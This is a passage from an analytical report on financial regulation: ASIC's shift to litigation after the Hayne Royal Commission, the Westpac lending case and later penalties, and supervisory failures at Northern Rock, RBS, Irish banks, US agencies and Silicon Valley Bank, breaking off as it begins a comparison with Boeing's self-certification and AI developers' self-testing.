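In its late 2018 reply to the Commission's interim report, ASIC promised more civil and criminal cases against large financial institutions and adopted "why not litigate?" as its starting point for every enforcement matter. By the time ASIC (2019) responded to the final report, it called this its "enforcement stance" and had begun an internal review of its enforcement work. Later that year it set up an Office of Enforcement, which partly separated the staff who brought cases from those who dealt with firms day to day.

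### More cases and larger penalties

Shortly after becoming ASIC's chair in 2018, James Shipton had called enforcement "intrusive, adversarial and expensive". Under the new policy his deputy, Daniel Crennan, said "we should be feared". Ashurst's *The Evolution of ASICs Enforcement Approach* (2021), a law firm's review of the period, shows that ASIC's practice changed too. In 2020 ASIC started 64 percent more civil penalty cases and 36 percent more criminal cases than in 2018. In the year to June 2019 it completed 25 civil cases, issued 14 infringement notices and accepted 10 enforceable undertakings. In the year to June 2021 it completed 46 civil cases, issued 3 notices and accepted 3 undertakings.

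Civil penalties rose from A$12.7 million to A$189.4 million over the same two years, or from about A$0.5 million to A$4.1 million per completed case. However, some civil cases do not seek a penalty, and a few large penalties can make up most of a year's total.

In 2019, Parliament raised the maximum penalties and introduced civil penalties for more kinds of breach. The higher limits did not apply to earlier conduct, so they took years to have their full effect. In 2023, a court fined ANZ only A$900,000 for breaking disclosure rules during a A$2.5 billion share sale in 2015, when the maximum was A$1 million. Most of the cases that ended in 2020–21 must also have concerned conduct from before the change, so the early rise in penalties was probably due more to the cases ASIC chose to bring than to the new limits.

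### The case ASIC lost

The best-known case of these years began before the policy. ASIC sued Westpac in 2017, according to *Full Federal Court dismisses ASIC's appeal against Westpac*, by Saville, Burgess and Phua, whose law firm acted for the bank. The case went to trial after Justice Perram refused to approve the A$35 million settlement.

Australian law requires a lender to assess whether a home loan will be "unsuitable" before making it. A loan is unsuitable if, among other things, the borrower will probably be unable to repay it, or could repay it only with substantial hardship. A separate provision forbids lenders from making unsuitable loans.

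The dispute concerned 261,987 loans that Westpac's automated system had conditionally approved between December 2011 and March 2015. Applicants declared their monthly living expenses on a form, and the system sent an application to a credit officer if those expenses exceeded 70 percent of the applicant's income. The system's main test checked whether the applicant's income would cover the loan repayments, other commitments, living costs and a safety buffer. For living costs, this test used a benchmark, the Household Expenditure Measure, instead of the expenses the applicant had declared.

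Suppose a borrower earns A$6,000 a month after tax and declares living expenses of A$4,000, and the benchmark for that household is A$2,500. The declared expenses are 67 percent of income, so the first test does not send the application to a credit officer. The main test then counts only the benchmark A$2,500 as living costs and treats the other A$1,500 as available for repayments. Borrowers had declared expenses above the benchmark in about 20 percent of the disputed loans.

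ASIC argued that a proper assessment had to take the declared expenses into account. It did not try to show that any of the loans was unsuitable. Perram dismissed the case in August 2019, holding that a lender "may do what it wants in the assessment process" but cannot make unsuitable loans. In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Westpac Banking Corporation* (2020), the Federal Court of Australia dismissed ASIC's appeal by two judges to one.

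Justice Gleeson, in the majority, held that the law lets a lender decide which reasonable inquiries to make and how to use the answers, as long as it assesses whether the loan is unsuitable for the particular borrower. ASIC had weakened its argument by accepting that the choice of method was "legitimately up to the lender" and that a lender need not use everything it learned. *ASIC's appeal against the Wagyu and Shiraz responsible lending decision has failed* (Hilder and Standen, 2020) reports that Justice Lee saw no way for a lender to tell from the law's wording which information it had to use to avoid a penalty.

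Justice Middleton dissented on this point. He read the duty to assess as separate from the ban on unsuitable loans, because Parliament wanted to prevent bad loans before anyone signed them. By the time a court punishes an unsuitable loan, part of the harm has already happened. On his reading, a lender could break the law by assessing loans poorly, even if every loan turned out well.

Middleton's reading would have made the duty more useful for preventing harm, but the majority's objection is hard to answer. If a law tells a firm to assess a risk without saying how, a court will be reluctant to punish the firm for choosing a method the regulator dislikes. The regulator can still punish bad results, but ASIC would have had to prove that individual borrowers were likely to suffer hardship, and could have done so only after they had taken on the debt.

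Under Braithwaite's 1982 scheme, Westpac would have submitted its lending rules for approval, and ASIC could have rejected the benchmark before the bank used it. But if ASIC had approved the rules, it would have had no case against Westpac for following them.

Supporters and critics of litigation can both cite this result. ASIC spent years in court, had to pay Westpac's costs and lost a A$35 million settlement that the bank had been willing to sign. But the settlement would have penalised Westpac for conduct that three of the four judges who considered it found lawful, and other lenders might have treated the settlement as a guide to the law. The case also gave ASIC the "judicial clarification of a cornerstone legal obligation on lenders" that it said it had sought (ASIC, 2020).

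Hayne had anticipated that ASIC might lose, and wrote that if the case revealed a gap in the law, Parliament should fill it as soon as reasonably practicable. But in July 2020 ASIC decided not to take the case to the High Court, citing "challenging economic circumstances" (Taylor, 2020, *ASIC runs up white flag on Westpac responsible lending*). The government then tried to scrap the responsible lending laws.

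### The government's economic goals

ASIC had begun to soften its approach during the COVID-19 pandemic. In March 2021 it introduced "express investigations", meant to be quicker and cheaper and to rely on firms' cooperation where possible. Deputy chair Karen Chester promised "nudges, not grudges" for good performers. A new chair, Joe Longo, and a new deputy chair, Sarah Court, took office that June.

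On 26 August 2021 the Treasurer, Josh Frydenberg, issued a new statement of expectations, which sets out what the government wants from ASIC. Frydenberg had earlier accused ASIC of working too closely with the banks. The Conversation reported that he now put a new clause at the top of the statement, asking ASIC to "identify and pursue opportunities to contribute to the government's economic goals", including recovery from the pandemic. He also asked it to minimise regulatory burdens and to consult the government and the Treasury when carrying out its policy-related functions.

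*ASIC's new Corporate Plan* (McInnes, Krechman and colleagues, 2021) compares the statement with the 2018 version, which had described reducing consumers' losses from misconduct as a key role of ASIC. The new statement called for "well targeted and proportionate" supervision and enforcement. ASIC's corporate plan for 2021–25 dropped the phrase "why not litigate?" and created a unit to reduce the cost of regulation.

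The Conversation's article treated this as a political retreat. It suggested "why not capitulate" as the new motto and argued that, after the evidence given to the Royal Commission, the banks had done nothing to earn leniency. Ashurst saw "an evolution, rather than a revolution". Longo and Court described themselves as litigators by trade and said ASIC would keep going to court, especially over serious harm to consumers, but would use other tools where they suited the case better. Hayne had also accepted the use of other tools if ASIC had a reason based on the public interest.

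A proportionate regulator reserves litigation for the most harmful breaches, many of which will involve large firms. If a regulator has to support economic recovery, however, it has a reason to be lenient with those firms, because the recovery depends on their lending. The statement's wording allowed either approach, so ASIC's later record is better evidence of what changed.

That record does not show a collapse in enforcement. Civil penalties were A$90.8 million in 2023–24 and A$104.1 million in 2024–25, according to Finance Magnates, well below the 2020–21 total but far above that of 2018–19. Over Longo's five years, investigations doubled and civil enforcement cases rose by 20 percent, according to ASIC (2026). Lower penalties in the middle of that period could reflect decisions made years earlier, since large cases take a long time. These totals also do not show whether ASIC passed over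 cases against big lenders that it would have brought under the old policy.

The economic goals outlasted the government that introduced them. In its *Statement of Expectations* (2026), Australia's Labor government asks ASIC to be "strong, effective and respected" in enforcing the law and to spend enough on enforcement to deter misconduct. It also asks ASIC to support economic growth and to balance reducing risk with "the need for efficiency, growth, and innovation". A government can change these priorities without changing any law.

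### "Comprehensively failed"

In July 2024, after a 20-month inquiry, the Australian Senate's Economics References Committee concluded that ASIC had "comprehensively failed to fulfil its regulatory remit". *Conclusions and recommendations*, from the committee's report, urged the government to consider splitting ASIC into a companies regulator and a financial conduct authority, an idea close to one Hayne had rejected. It also recommended that regulators prioritise litigating all serious suspected breaches of corporations law, which would largely restore the 2018 policy.

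The committee's main complaint was that ASIC acted too late or failed to act on reports of misconduct. Victims of Courtenay House, an investment scheme, were still depositing money in the weeks and months before ASIC stopped it. ASIC replied that it was in court almost every day and had opened around 180 investigations in the previous year (Ford, 2024, *'Not a capable regulator'*). But those figures leave out the matters ASIC did not pursue. Longo conceded that ASIC did not pursue some of them because it lacked the money, according to Parliament of Australia's *Resourcing and capabilities*, another chapter of the committee's report.

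The finding came from a divided committee. *Andrew Bragg's Senate probe calls for 'failed' Australian Securities and Investments Commission* described the committee as dominated by the opposition Coalition, and its chair, Senator Andrew Bragg, was an outspoken critic of ASIC. The Labor senators objected that the report reduced complex evidence to "little more than a headline" and proposed splitting ASIC without explaining how the split would work. They also said they had been given 24 hours to read it. But they agreed that ASIC could do better, particularly in responding to people who report misconduct, so they did not formally dissent in Parliament of Australia's *Government Senators' additional comments*.

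The government's response was due by early October 2024, according to the law firm Murrays Legal. The government tabled it almost two years late, on 27 August 2026 (Australian Government, *Australian Securities and Investments Commission report*, 2026). ASIC was still a single agency then.

### The record year

ASIC had just reported A$830 million in civil penalties for the year to June 2026, two-thirds of it from two matters. The total was about eight times the previous year's.

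The largest was a penalty of A$300.2 million against Union Standard, a broker, and two companies that had sold high-risk bets on market prices under its licence. Customers of those two companies lost more than A$83 million. But Union Standard and one of the others went into liquidation in 2020 (ASIC, 2026), and together they owe A$186.1 million of the penalty, which is probably more than liquidators can recover. The penalty may still deter other brokers, but it cannot change how the collapsed companies behave. ASIC began the case in December 2020, when "why not litigate?" was still its policy, so much of the record for 2025–26 comes from a decision made more than five years earlier.

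Without Union Standard, the total is about A$530 million, still five times the previous year's. Almost half of this came from ANZ, which admitted misconduct in four cases in September 2025. It had misled the government over a A$14 billion bond sale and inflated its reported bond trading. It had also ignored requests for help from customers in financial difficulty, failed to pay promised interest and kept fees it had charged to dead customers.

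ANZ and ASIC jointly asked the court for penalties of A$240 million. Justice Jonathan Beach raised the penalty for the inflated trading reports from A$40 million to A$50 million, bringing the total to A$250 million, according to ASIC's *Federal Court orders $250 million combined penalties against ANZ* (2025). The court ordered the other penalties as the two sides had agreed, so 96 percent of the final amount was negotiated.

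This process was still tougher than the undertakings Hayne criticised. ANZ admitted specific breaches and signed statements of agreed facts, and the breaches went before a judge, who ruled on them and could have refused the deal. If ANZ breaks the law again, ASIC can cite those rulings to seek a heavier penalty.

ASIC has also become much more willing to sue large banks. It has brought 11 civil penalty cases against ANZ alone since 2016, compared with 10 civil cases against all four major banks in the decade or so that Hayne examined. The periods overlap by about two years, but the difference is still large. ASIC now also goes to court over late reporting, which it had never done as of April 2018. In 2026 a court ordered Mercer Super, a superannuation trustee, to pay A$10.3 million for reporting failures, including not telling ASIC about significant breaches.

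The mix of tools has changed less than one would expect from the penalties. Between January 2008 and May 2018, ASIC began about 27 civil cases and accepted about 19 undertakings a year on average. In 2025–26 it began 32 civil cases, six fewer than the year before, and in the first half of that year it accepted only 5 undertakings. So the shift towards the courts came more from a fall in undertakings than from a rise in cases. These comparisons are rough, because agencies can count cases differently. For example, the 38 civil cases that ASIC began in 2024–25 involved 195 defendants, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ASIC issues latest annual report* (2025), so counting defendants would give a total about five times as high.

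ASIC is using infringement notices again, but with larger penalties. Its *Summary of enforcement outcomes* lists 22 notices worth A$6.9 million in the second half of 2025, an average of about A$314,000. The notices it issued to the major banks before 2018 averaged less than A$29,000. Some recent notices fit Hayne's advice to reserve such notices for administrative failings. For example, four companies in the Canva software group received notices totalling A$792,000 for filing their financial reports late.

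Whether ASIC can keep this up depends partly on money. In May 2026 Longo told a parliamentary committee that the special fund for large cases would fall to its minimum viable level by the end of June, and that ASIC would struggle to maintain its enforcement program unless the government refilled the fund. Libatique's *ASIC sounds alarm on dwindling enforcement fund* also reports Longo's warning that "we cannot litigate our way out of every problem". The 2024 Senate report had recommended funding ASIC more directly from the fines it wins.

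### Have the penalties deterred anyone?

A record total shows that ASIC and the courts were active, but the total could rise either because ASIC caught more of the existing misconduct or because misconduct increased.

For a bank that cares only about money, some of the new penalties may still be too low. ASIC estimated that ANZ's bond trading cost the government up to A$26 million, and the court imposed A$80 million for unconscionable conduct in that deal. If the bank gained as much as the government lost, the penalty would deter it only if it expected a chance of punishment of at least

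26 / 80 ≈ 0.33, or about one in three.

The penalty for ignoring customers in difficulty was much larger relative to the sums involved. ANZ failed to respond to 488 customers' hardship notices and later paid affected customers A$92,687, while the court fined it A$40 million, more than 400 times as much. ANZ may have saved more than it paid those customers by running a poor system, but the failure does not look like a calculated risk. ASIC warned the bank about its hardship process in June 2023, and some failures continued until September 2024. As with Allied Chemical's pesticide, a penalty has little effect if nobody with authority weighs it against the cost of fixing the problem.

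Earlier penalties did not prevent serious new breaches by ANZ. Courts imposed seven penalties on the bank between 2017 and 2023, worth A$75.9 million in total. Much of the misconduct in the 2025 cases came after most of those penalties. The bond sale took place in April 2023, and the bank was still advertising incorrect savings rates in early 2025. The penalties may still have had some effect, since ANZ might have behaved worse without them and ASIC may have been watching it more closely.

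Banks other than ANZ also neglected customers in difficulty. In the same financial year, courts ordered Westpac to pay A$26 million, and National Australia Bank and a subsidiary to pay A$15.5 million, for similar failures.

Penalties are also meant to deter other firms, and the evidence from mortgage offset accounts is mixed at best. These are savings accounts whose balance reduces the interest a borrower pays on a home loan. ANZ's A$25 million penalty in 2022 was partly for failing to give customers the benefits it had promised with these accounts. *Senate launches inquiry into bank offset failures, ASIC flaws* (Tchetchenian, 2026) reports that ASIC has since reviewed eight lenders and found that they frequently failed to set up, link or monitor the accounts correctly. Banks paid more than A$55 million in compensation for failures identified in reports from September 2023 to August 2025.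 Some of those failures may have begun before the 2022 penalty, so they don't clearly show that other banks ignored it. The Senate committee is now examining the accounts and whether ASIC imposes adequate consequences, and is due to report by June 2027.

No published study appears to measure whether the change in policy reduced misconduct. Such a study would need an estimate of how often banks break the law that does not depend on how hard ASIC is looking, such as one based on repeated checks of random samples of customer accounts. ASIC is still developing its own measures. In its *Annual performance statements* (2025), it called 2024–25 a transitional year and said it would first report against new performance measures in its next annual report.

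## Did financial supervision in Britain, Ireland and the United States fail for the same reasons?

The Australian banks that Hayne examined mistreated their customers but remained solvent. In Britain, Ireland and the United States, supervised banks collapsed, and official inquiries then asked what the supervisors had known and done. Some supervisors had not realised how much danger a bank was in, while others had recorded serious problems for years without making the bank fix them. Most of the cases involve some of both failures, for reasons that differ between agencies.

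### Northern Rock

Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) oversaw both the soundness of banks and their treatment of customers, work that Australia divides between APRA and ASIC. Its first major embarrassment was Northern Rock, a mortgage lender that relied heavily on borrowing from financial markets. When the bank could no longer borrow enough there in 2007, it needed emergency loans from the Bank of England.

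Eighteen months earlier, an FSA panel had decided that Northern Rock merited the lightest form of supervision and had lengthened the time between its major reviews from two years to three, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008). The FSA's internal auditors later found that supervisors had held only eight of their regular meetings with the bank between January 2005 and early August 2007, or about one every four months. The supervisors had not given the bank a list of problems to fix, and responsibility for it had passed through three departments. *FSA admits Northern Rock failures and launches reforms*, a news report on the audit, adds that key meetings were not recorded and that too few people worked on the bank.

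The FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, admitted that this was below an acceptable standard. But he said it was "impossible to judge" whether better supervision would have changed the outcome (Langton, 2008, *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse*). The FSA's board also confirmed its support for "more principles-based regulation" (press release in Mondo Visione, *UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance supervision*). The board thought the approach was sound but that staff had carried it out badly.

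### "More principles-based" regulation at RBS

That explanation did not fit the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), which failed in October 2008 and needed £45.5 billion of new capital from the government. The FSA's *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011) found that, with one exception, the bank's supervisors had largely done what their managers expected of them, and it blamed the approach to supervision instead.

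The FSA was moving towards principles-based regulation, which replaced many detailed rules with broad duties, such as treating customers fairly. The principles had the legal status of rules, so the FSA could punish a firm for breaking one. The FSA also scored each firm on how much harm it could cause and how likely that harm was, and supervised low-scoring firms less closely.

From 2006 a firm could earn a "regulatory dividend" by being well managed and open with the FSA. The reward might be less frequent assessments, fewer required actions or a lower capital requirement. The base of Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid is similarly gentle, but their regulator responds to how a firm actually behaves. The FSA did little testing of its own to find out how firms behaved, relying instead on assurances from managers and on firms' own audit, compliance and risk departments. The reviewers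 also objected that the dividend rewarded firms for cooperation and controls that should have been the minimum.

RBS received the dividend in both 2006 and 2007. The FSA gave the bank 42 issues to deal with in 2005 and 16 in October 2007. It sent the second list just after RBS led the takeover of a Dutch bank, ABN AMRO, and about a month after the rescue of Northern Rock. In the accompanying letter, the FSA did not assess the risks of the takeover. RBS had bought ABN AMRO after receiving information that filled "two lever arch folders and a CD". The FSA had no formal duty to approve the purchase and regarded strategy as a matter for the bank's board.

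In 2005 RBS's supervisors identified the size and growth of its commercial property lending as a key risk and considered capping its commercial lending. They decided that growth targets were for the bank to set and asked it to improve its stress tests, which estimate losses in a severe downturn. RBS's board and senior managers made little apparent progress with the tests, but the supervisors did not reconsider a cap. They also let the bank's chief executive suggest changes to their draft 2005 letter to his board. The reviewers thought the supervisors should have refused two of these changes, one of which may have softened the warning about corporate lending.

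The team supervising RBS was also very small. It had seven people in early 2005 and the equivalent of four and a half by October 2007, because the FSA had merged it with the Barclays team and then moved staff to deal with the wider market crisis. RBS had 226,400 employees at the end of that year, about 50,000 for each supervisor. One person covered the investment banking of both RBS and Barclays. When that person left in September 2007, a colleague did the work on top of existing duties until a replacement arrived about seven months later. By June 2011 the RBS team had 23 people.

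The reviewers pointed out that the team held 511 meetings with RBS from 2005 to October 2008, compared with an average of 472 for its peer group. But only 119 of those meetings were part of the formal schedule of contact with people such as senior managers and heads of control departments, against a peer average of 204.

Only one of the 61 major topics that the FSA's board discussed between January 2006 and July 2007 concerned the soundness of banks. A series of scandals over the sale of pensions, mortgages and investments had made the treatment of customers seem more urgent. The FSA's *The Turner Review* (2009), by its new chairman, Adair Turner, examined the causes of the wider crisis. It blamed economic imbalances, financial innovation of little social value, weak rules on capital and liquidity and, underlying these, an exaggerated faith in self-correcting markets, according to The Global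 Treasurer's *The FSA Publishes the Turner Review* (2009).

### The demand for a light touch

British politicians openly called for gentle supervision. In May 2005 Gordon Brown, then finance minister, promised "not just a light touch but a limited touch". The same month, the prime minister, Tony Blair, complained that heavy-handed supervision by the FSA was impeding business. The FSA's chairman, Callum McCarthy, wrote back to reassure him, citing the team of six that supervised HSBC, one of the world's largest banks. The FSA's board saw the letter and did not object.

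The FSA's reviewers thought it "almost certain" that any proposal for tougher supervision before summer 2007 would have met extensive complaints about harm to London's competitiveness. Euromoney's *FSA exonerates RBS executives and itself* critically summarised the defence as a claim that the staff had put in an honest performance "in implementing a lousy regulatory system". An agency investigating its own failure has a reason to stress outside pressure, but McCarthy's letter shows that the pressure was real.

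Despite these complaints, the FSA could have tightened its rules on liquidity, a bank's ability to pay what it owes each day, without waiting for other countries, even though international agreements set the capital rules. Its senior managers had consciously made liquidity a low priority. They shared the politicians' belief that the financial system had become safer, so they supervised the banks lightly without being forced to.

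### Ireland's eight years of letters

Ireland set up its Financial Regulator in 2003 as part of the central bank. Five years later, the state had to guarantee the liabilities of the country's banks. In *Reflections on the Irish Banking Crisis*, Whelan (2025) calls the poor supervision before the guarantee "the single biggest economic policy mistake in Irish history".

The fullest account of that supervision is *The Irish Banking Crisis* (Honohan, Donovan and colleagues, 2010). Patrick Honohan became governor of the central bank after the crisis, so he was not judging his own decisions. His team read the regulator's confidential files and conducted about 120 hours of interviews.

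The files show that the central bank knew about one bank's failings before the Financial Regulator existed. The law prevented the team from naming the bank. In August 2000 an official wrote that there were "failings at every level" and recommended tough action. For the next eight years the authorities repeatedly wrote to the bank about a problem, received a promise to fix it, and later found the same problem or a similar one. At one point they considered prosecution but chose milder measures, which did not work. They could have used a licence condition to limit the bank's growth until it had better management, but they did not. Honohan and colleagues considered this an extreme case, but other banks' files contained the same drawn-out exchanges.

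The regulator had the power to do more. From 2005 it could fine a firm up to €5 million and an individual up to €500,000, and disqualify people from management. It imposed two sanctions in 2006 and five in 2007, mainly on small firms and intermediaries, and none on a bank before the crisis of 2008. Honohan and colleagues summed up the regulator's approach as "Walk softly and carry no stick". In October 2008 the regulator fined the lender Irish Nationwide €50,000, 1 percent of the maximum, after an employee sent an email that used the state guarantee to attract business. The finance minister and the prime minister had already condemned the email.

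Like the FSA, the regulator favoured principles over detailed rules, but it made its principles even harder to enforce. It published nine, including requirements to act prudently and have sound governance, but never put them into a formal code, so it could not use its sanctions procedure against a bank that broke one. It also planned to require directors to state that their firms were complying with the law, and to issue a governance code for banks. The industry strongly resisted the directors' statements, and the Department of Finance asked the regulator not to go ahead with them without further discussion. One objection was that the statements were inconsistent with a principles-based approach. The regulator dropped them and postponed the governance code.

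In December 2007, the supervisors inspected how five banks were handling large loans to five property developers, but they did not draw the obvious conclusion from what they found. One developer had refused to state his net worth in writing. One bank had underestimated another developer's debts to other lenders by about €1 billion. Another bank had counted more than €100 million of its own lending to a developer as part of his wealth. All five banks said they had no concerns about repayment, and they were wrong about every borrower. The inspectors classed most of these findings as "medium priority", and their closing meetings with the banks lasted 20 to 30 minutes.

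Honohan and colleagues give several reasons for the Irish regulator's timidity. Bankers could appeal directly to senior regulators, who sometimes set aside junior supervisors' demands. The regulator feared losing in court. The law also required the central bank and regulator to promote Ireland's financial industry, but only in ways consistent with financial stability. Officials worried that strict rules would make Irish banks lose market share or set off a collapse in confidence. The team thought this deference might partly amount to regulatory capture.

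The Irish regulator was also short of staff. In 2005, three people supervised both Bank of Ireland and Anglo Irish Bank, which later collapsed. Between 2003 and 2008, the assets of supervised banks grew to about two and a half times their 2003 level, while the number of banking supervisors rose from 44.5 to 48.

In one notable case, the regulator did make a bank raise its minimum capital ratio from 9 to 11 percent over several years. This was a serious measure, but the law kept it secret at the time. Outsiders who count only published penalties will therefore miss some of what a bank supervisor does.

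### Three American agencies

The United States had detailed banking laws and far more supervisors. According to figures cited by Honohan and colleagues, regulation in 2005 cost €177 per €1 million of bank assets in the United States, compared with €14 in Ireland and €10 in Britain. American banks failed too, and failures at three agencies show different ways a well-staffed system can break down.

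The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) lacked the legal power to compel the largest investment banks to accept supervision as whole groups. In 2004 it created a voluntary programme instead, which covered parent companies over which it had little authority. Banks that joined could use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they needed. The SEC's inspector general reported in 2008 that staff had known about the heavy borrowing of one member, Bear Stearns, and its concentration in mortgage securities, but had not acted to limit either. Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008 while still meeting the programme's capital and liquidity requirements. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the programme that September and said it had been flawed from the start because banks could opt in or out. A supervisor in that position cannot escalate to the tougher sanctions in the upper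 half of the enforcement pyramid, because a firm that dislikes its demands can leave.

The Office of Thrift Supervision had strong powers, but it depended on the firms it supervised for its income. The largest of these firms was Washington Mutual, a lender with about $300 billion in assets, which failed in September 2008. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), a US Senate subcommittee report, found that the agency's examiners had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies there from 2004 to 2008. The agency mostly accepted the bank's promises to correct its lending practices instead of ordering it to do so. Washington Mutual's fees made up 12 to 15 percent of the agency's revenue, and the agency's director called the bank "my largest constituent" in an email. Lenders could also change regulators by changing the type of licence they held, as the mortgage company Countrywide did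 when it moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007. This doesn't prove that fees caused the leniency, but if the agency was strict, it risked losing Washington Mutual's fees to another regulator.

Neither explains the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023. The bank had put much of its deposits into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose, and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. Its supervisor, the Federal Reserve, had ample legal powers and did not depend on the bank's fees. Yet the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, which are formal notices to fix a weakness. That was about three times as many as its peers had, according to News Sniffer's *Key Takeaways From Regulatory Review of Bank Failures*.

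The Federal Reserve's (2023) review of its own conduct concluded that supervisors had not fully appreciated Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses and had not done enough about those they did identify. The dates in the review show that they escalated slowly. The oldest open finding was from June 2019. In November 2021 supervisors issued six findings about how the bank managed its liquidity, and in May 2022 they found fault with its board, internal audit and risk management. They began work on an enforcement action in August 2022, nine months after the liquidity findings, and had not finished it when the bank failed seven months later. The bank had also been without a chief risk officer since April 2022. Davis Polk's *Federal Reserve and FDIC reports* explains that supervisors decided not to cite the bank for this breach of the rules because it was looking for a new one.

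The Federal Reserve's review attributes part of the delay to a change in culture. Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting, although no written policy required this. In 2021 supervisors told Silicon Valley Bank to expect a formal agreement about its information technology, then dropped the idea because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. The Federal Reserve had also raised the asset threshold for stricter supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion, which delayed the stricter regime for Silicon Valley Bank by at least three years. Supervisors who might have prepared the bank earlier knew that senior officials did not want them to apply the tougher standards ahead of time.

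It is not certain how much the culture mattered. The Federal Reserve's inspector general also investigated, and was harder on the supervisors themselves. According to Davis Polk's *Silicon Valley Bank failure*, the inspector general's report did not blame a less assertive culture. The *Preface* (2023) to the Federal Reserve's own review warns that staff wrote the review in under seven weeks and with the benefit of hindsight.

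A different criticism is that the supervisors focused on the wrong risks. A witness told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that the remedy was to direct examiners towards the core risks to a bank's finances, rather than simply to toughen supervision or add rules. The list of findings gives this some support. Of the 31 findings, at least a dozen concerned information technology and data security, six liquidity, and only one interest rates. That one, about how the bank modelled interest rate risk, dates from November 2022, after most of the year's rise in rates.

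### Trust and credible enforcement

Julia Black, a law professor at the London School of Economics, analysed the weaknesses of the British and Irish approach in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles-Based Regulation* (2008). One of her seven paradoxes concerns enforcement. Firms will take a broad principle seriously only if the regulator sometimes punishes breaches. But if it punishes too readily, firms stop using their own judgement and demand detailed guidance on what is safe, until the principles become rules again.

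Another of Black's paradoxes is that principles can build trust between a regulator and a firm, but work only if some trust already exists. The firm has to believe that the regulator will not use hindsight to punish an honest interpretation, and the regulator has to believe that the firm is trying to achieve the principle's purpose rather than looking for a convenient reading of it. Black also observed that principles leave difficult decisions to a firm's compliance staff, who may be overwhelmed.

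The chair of Ireland's Financial Regulator likewise told the industry that a principles-based approach required trust on both sides. The regulator then continued to trust a bank that had been breaking its promises since 2000. The FSA's regulatory dividend had a similar defect, because the FSA checked firms less when they made a good impression, which only more checking could have confirmed. In March 2009 Sants conceded that a principles-based approach does not work with people who have no principles.

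Principles are hard to enforce, even for a willing regulator. After RBS failed, the FSA carried out one of its most intensive investigations but brought no case over the failure. Its lawyers needed to show that particular people had been dishonest or had acted beyond the bounds of reasonable judgement. They thought a case over the ABN AMRO purchase had a minimal chance of success because there were "no codes or standards against which to judge whether due diligence is adequate". Other companies had made hostile takeovers on similarly thin information. ASIC ran into the same problem in its case against Westpac.

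Writing down the standard is only part of the remedy, because firms find ways around any rule book and some aspects of prudent banking are impossible to codify. A regulator needs both rules and principles, and Honohan and colleagues call the choice between them "a false dichotomy". They thought the Irish regulator was unusual mainly in how far it deferred to the banks' managers.

### Would detailed rules have worked?

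A rival explanation is that supervisors misjudged the risk. If so, stricter rules or a tougher attitude would have made little difference, because supervisors don't escalate against a bank they think is safe. Peter Nyberg's official Irish inquiry was titled *Misjudging Risk*, and Honohan and colleagues found that the regulator's staff never believed any bank was in serious underlying difficulty.

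Capital rules provide the best evidence for this view. They were detailed, binding and internationally agreed. Until the end of 2007, RBS had to hold capital according to fixed weights for each type of loan. Basel II then let large banks calculate the weights with their own models, if the regulator approved them. This resembled Braithwaite's scheme of 1982, with models in place of rules. Checking the models took up much of the FSA's specialist staff's time in 2006 and 2007 and did nothing to make RBS safer. The reviewers estimated that, on the stricter definition adopted after the crisis, RBS had about £2 of core capital to absorb losses for every £100 of risk-weighted assets at the end of 2007.

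Outside experts were no more alarmed. Britain's National Audit Office reviewed the FSA favourably in April 2007, and the International Monetary Fund gave Ireland a relatively glowing assessment in 2006. In the United States, the Federal Reserve's board rated its San Francisco branch, which supervised Silicon Valley Bank, as "strong" or "effective" every year from 2019 to 2022.

The capital rules failed because they required too little capital, and regulators could have set the amount higher. The post-crisis standard requires a bank like RBS to hold at least 9.5 percent capital in normal times or face limits on its dividends. The FSA's reviewers found that this rule would have stopped RBS from bidding for ABN AMRO and from paying any dividends from 2005 onwards. Such a rule works even if supervisors are complacent, because they do not have to predict which bank will fail, but complacent regulators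 are unlikely to write it. The Federal Reserve was more modest about stricter requirements at Silicon Valley Bank, saying they "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient, as quoted in Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023).

Misjudged risk therefore explains a good deal about RBS, but much less about Washington Mutual or the Irish bank with failings at every level. At both of those banks, examiners had described the problems in writing years before the collapse. They may not have foreseen insolvency, but a supervisor can require a bank to verify its borrowers' wealth, or obey its own lending limits, without knowing when property prices will fall.

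### The comparison with Australia

ASIC's dealings with the major banks most closely resemble the Irish case, because both regulators kept accepting promises from large banks when they could have imposed harsher sanctions. In Australia, Britain and Ireland, governments also asked regulators to consider competitiveness or growth, which gave them a respectable reason to hold back.

How a country divides the work between agencies seems to matter less. The FSA oversaw both firms' soundness and their treatment of customers, and it neglected soundness after a run of mis-selling scandals. Australia gave the two jobs to separate agencies, but neither adequately protected superannuation members.

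ASIC has less of an excuse than the FSA. It did not need to forecast a property crash to see that charging customers for advice they never received was wrong. The FSA's supervisors had to judge whether a profitable bank with growing assets was taking too much risk, when almost every authority they might have consulted thought it was not.

Hayne's remedy of asking "Why not litigate?" suits misconduct that has already happened, but it also works poorly for a bank that is running out of money. Such a bank needs a supervisor who can make it raise capital or stop growing before it has clearly broken any law. Litigation after a collapse comes too late to prevent the losses. Australian customers could still receive refunds years after the banks had overcharged them, but by the time the FSA's lawyers had finished their work on RBS, the government's £45.5 billion stake was worth about £20 billion.

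## What happened where firms or paid certifiers judged the safety of products?

AI developers, like aircraft makers, do much of the safety testing of their own products. The American aviation regulator lets manufacturers' employees certify much of each new aircraft. British manufacturers of construction products paid outside bodies to test and certify them. People died under both arrangements, and official inquiries examined how the dangerous products had been approved.

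### How Boeing employees came to certify Boeing aircraft

An American manufacturer needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before it can sell a new type of aircraft. For more than 50 years, the FAA has delegated part of the checking. The fullest account of how delegation worked for the Boeing 737 MAX is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation.

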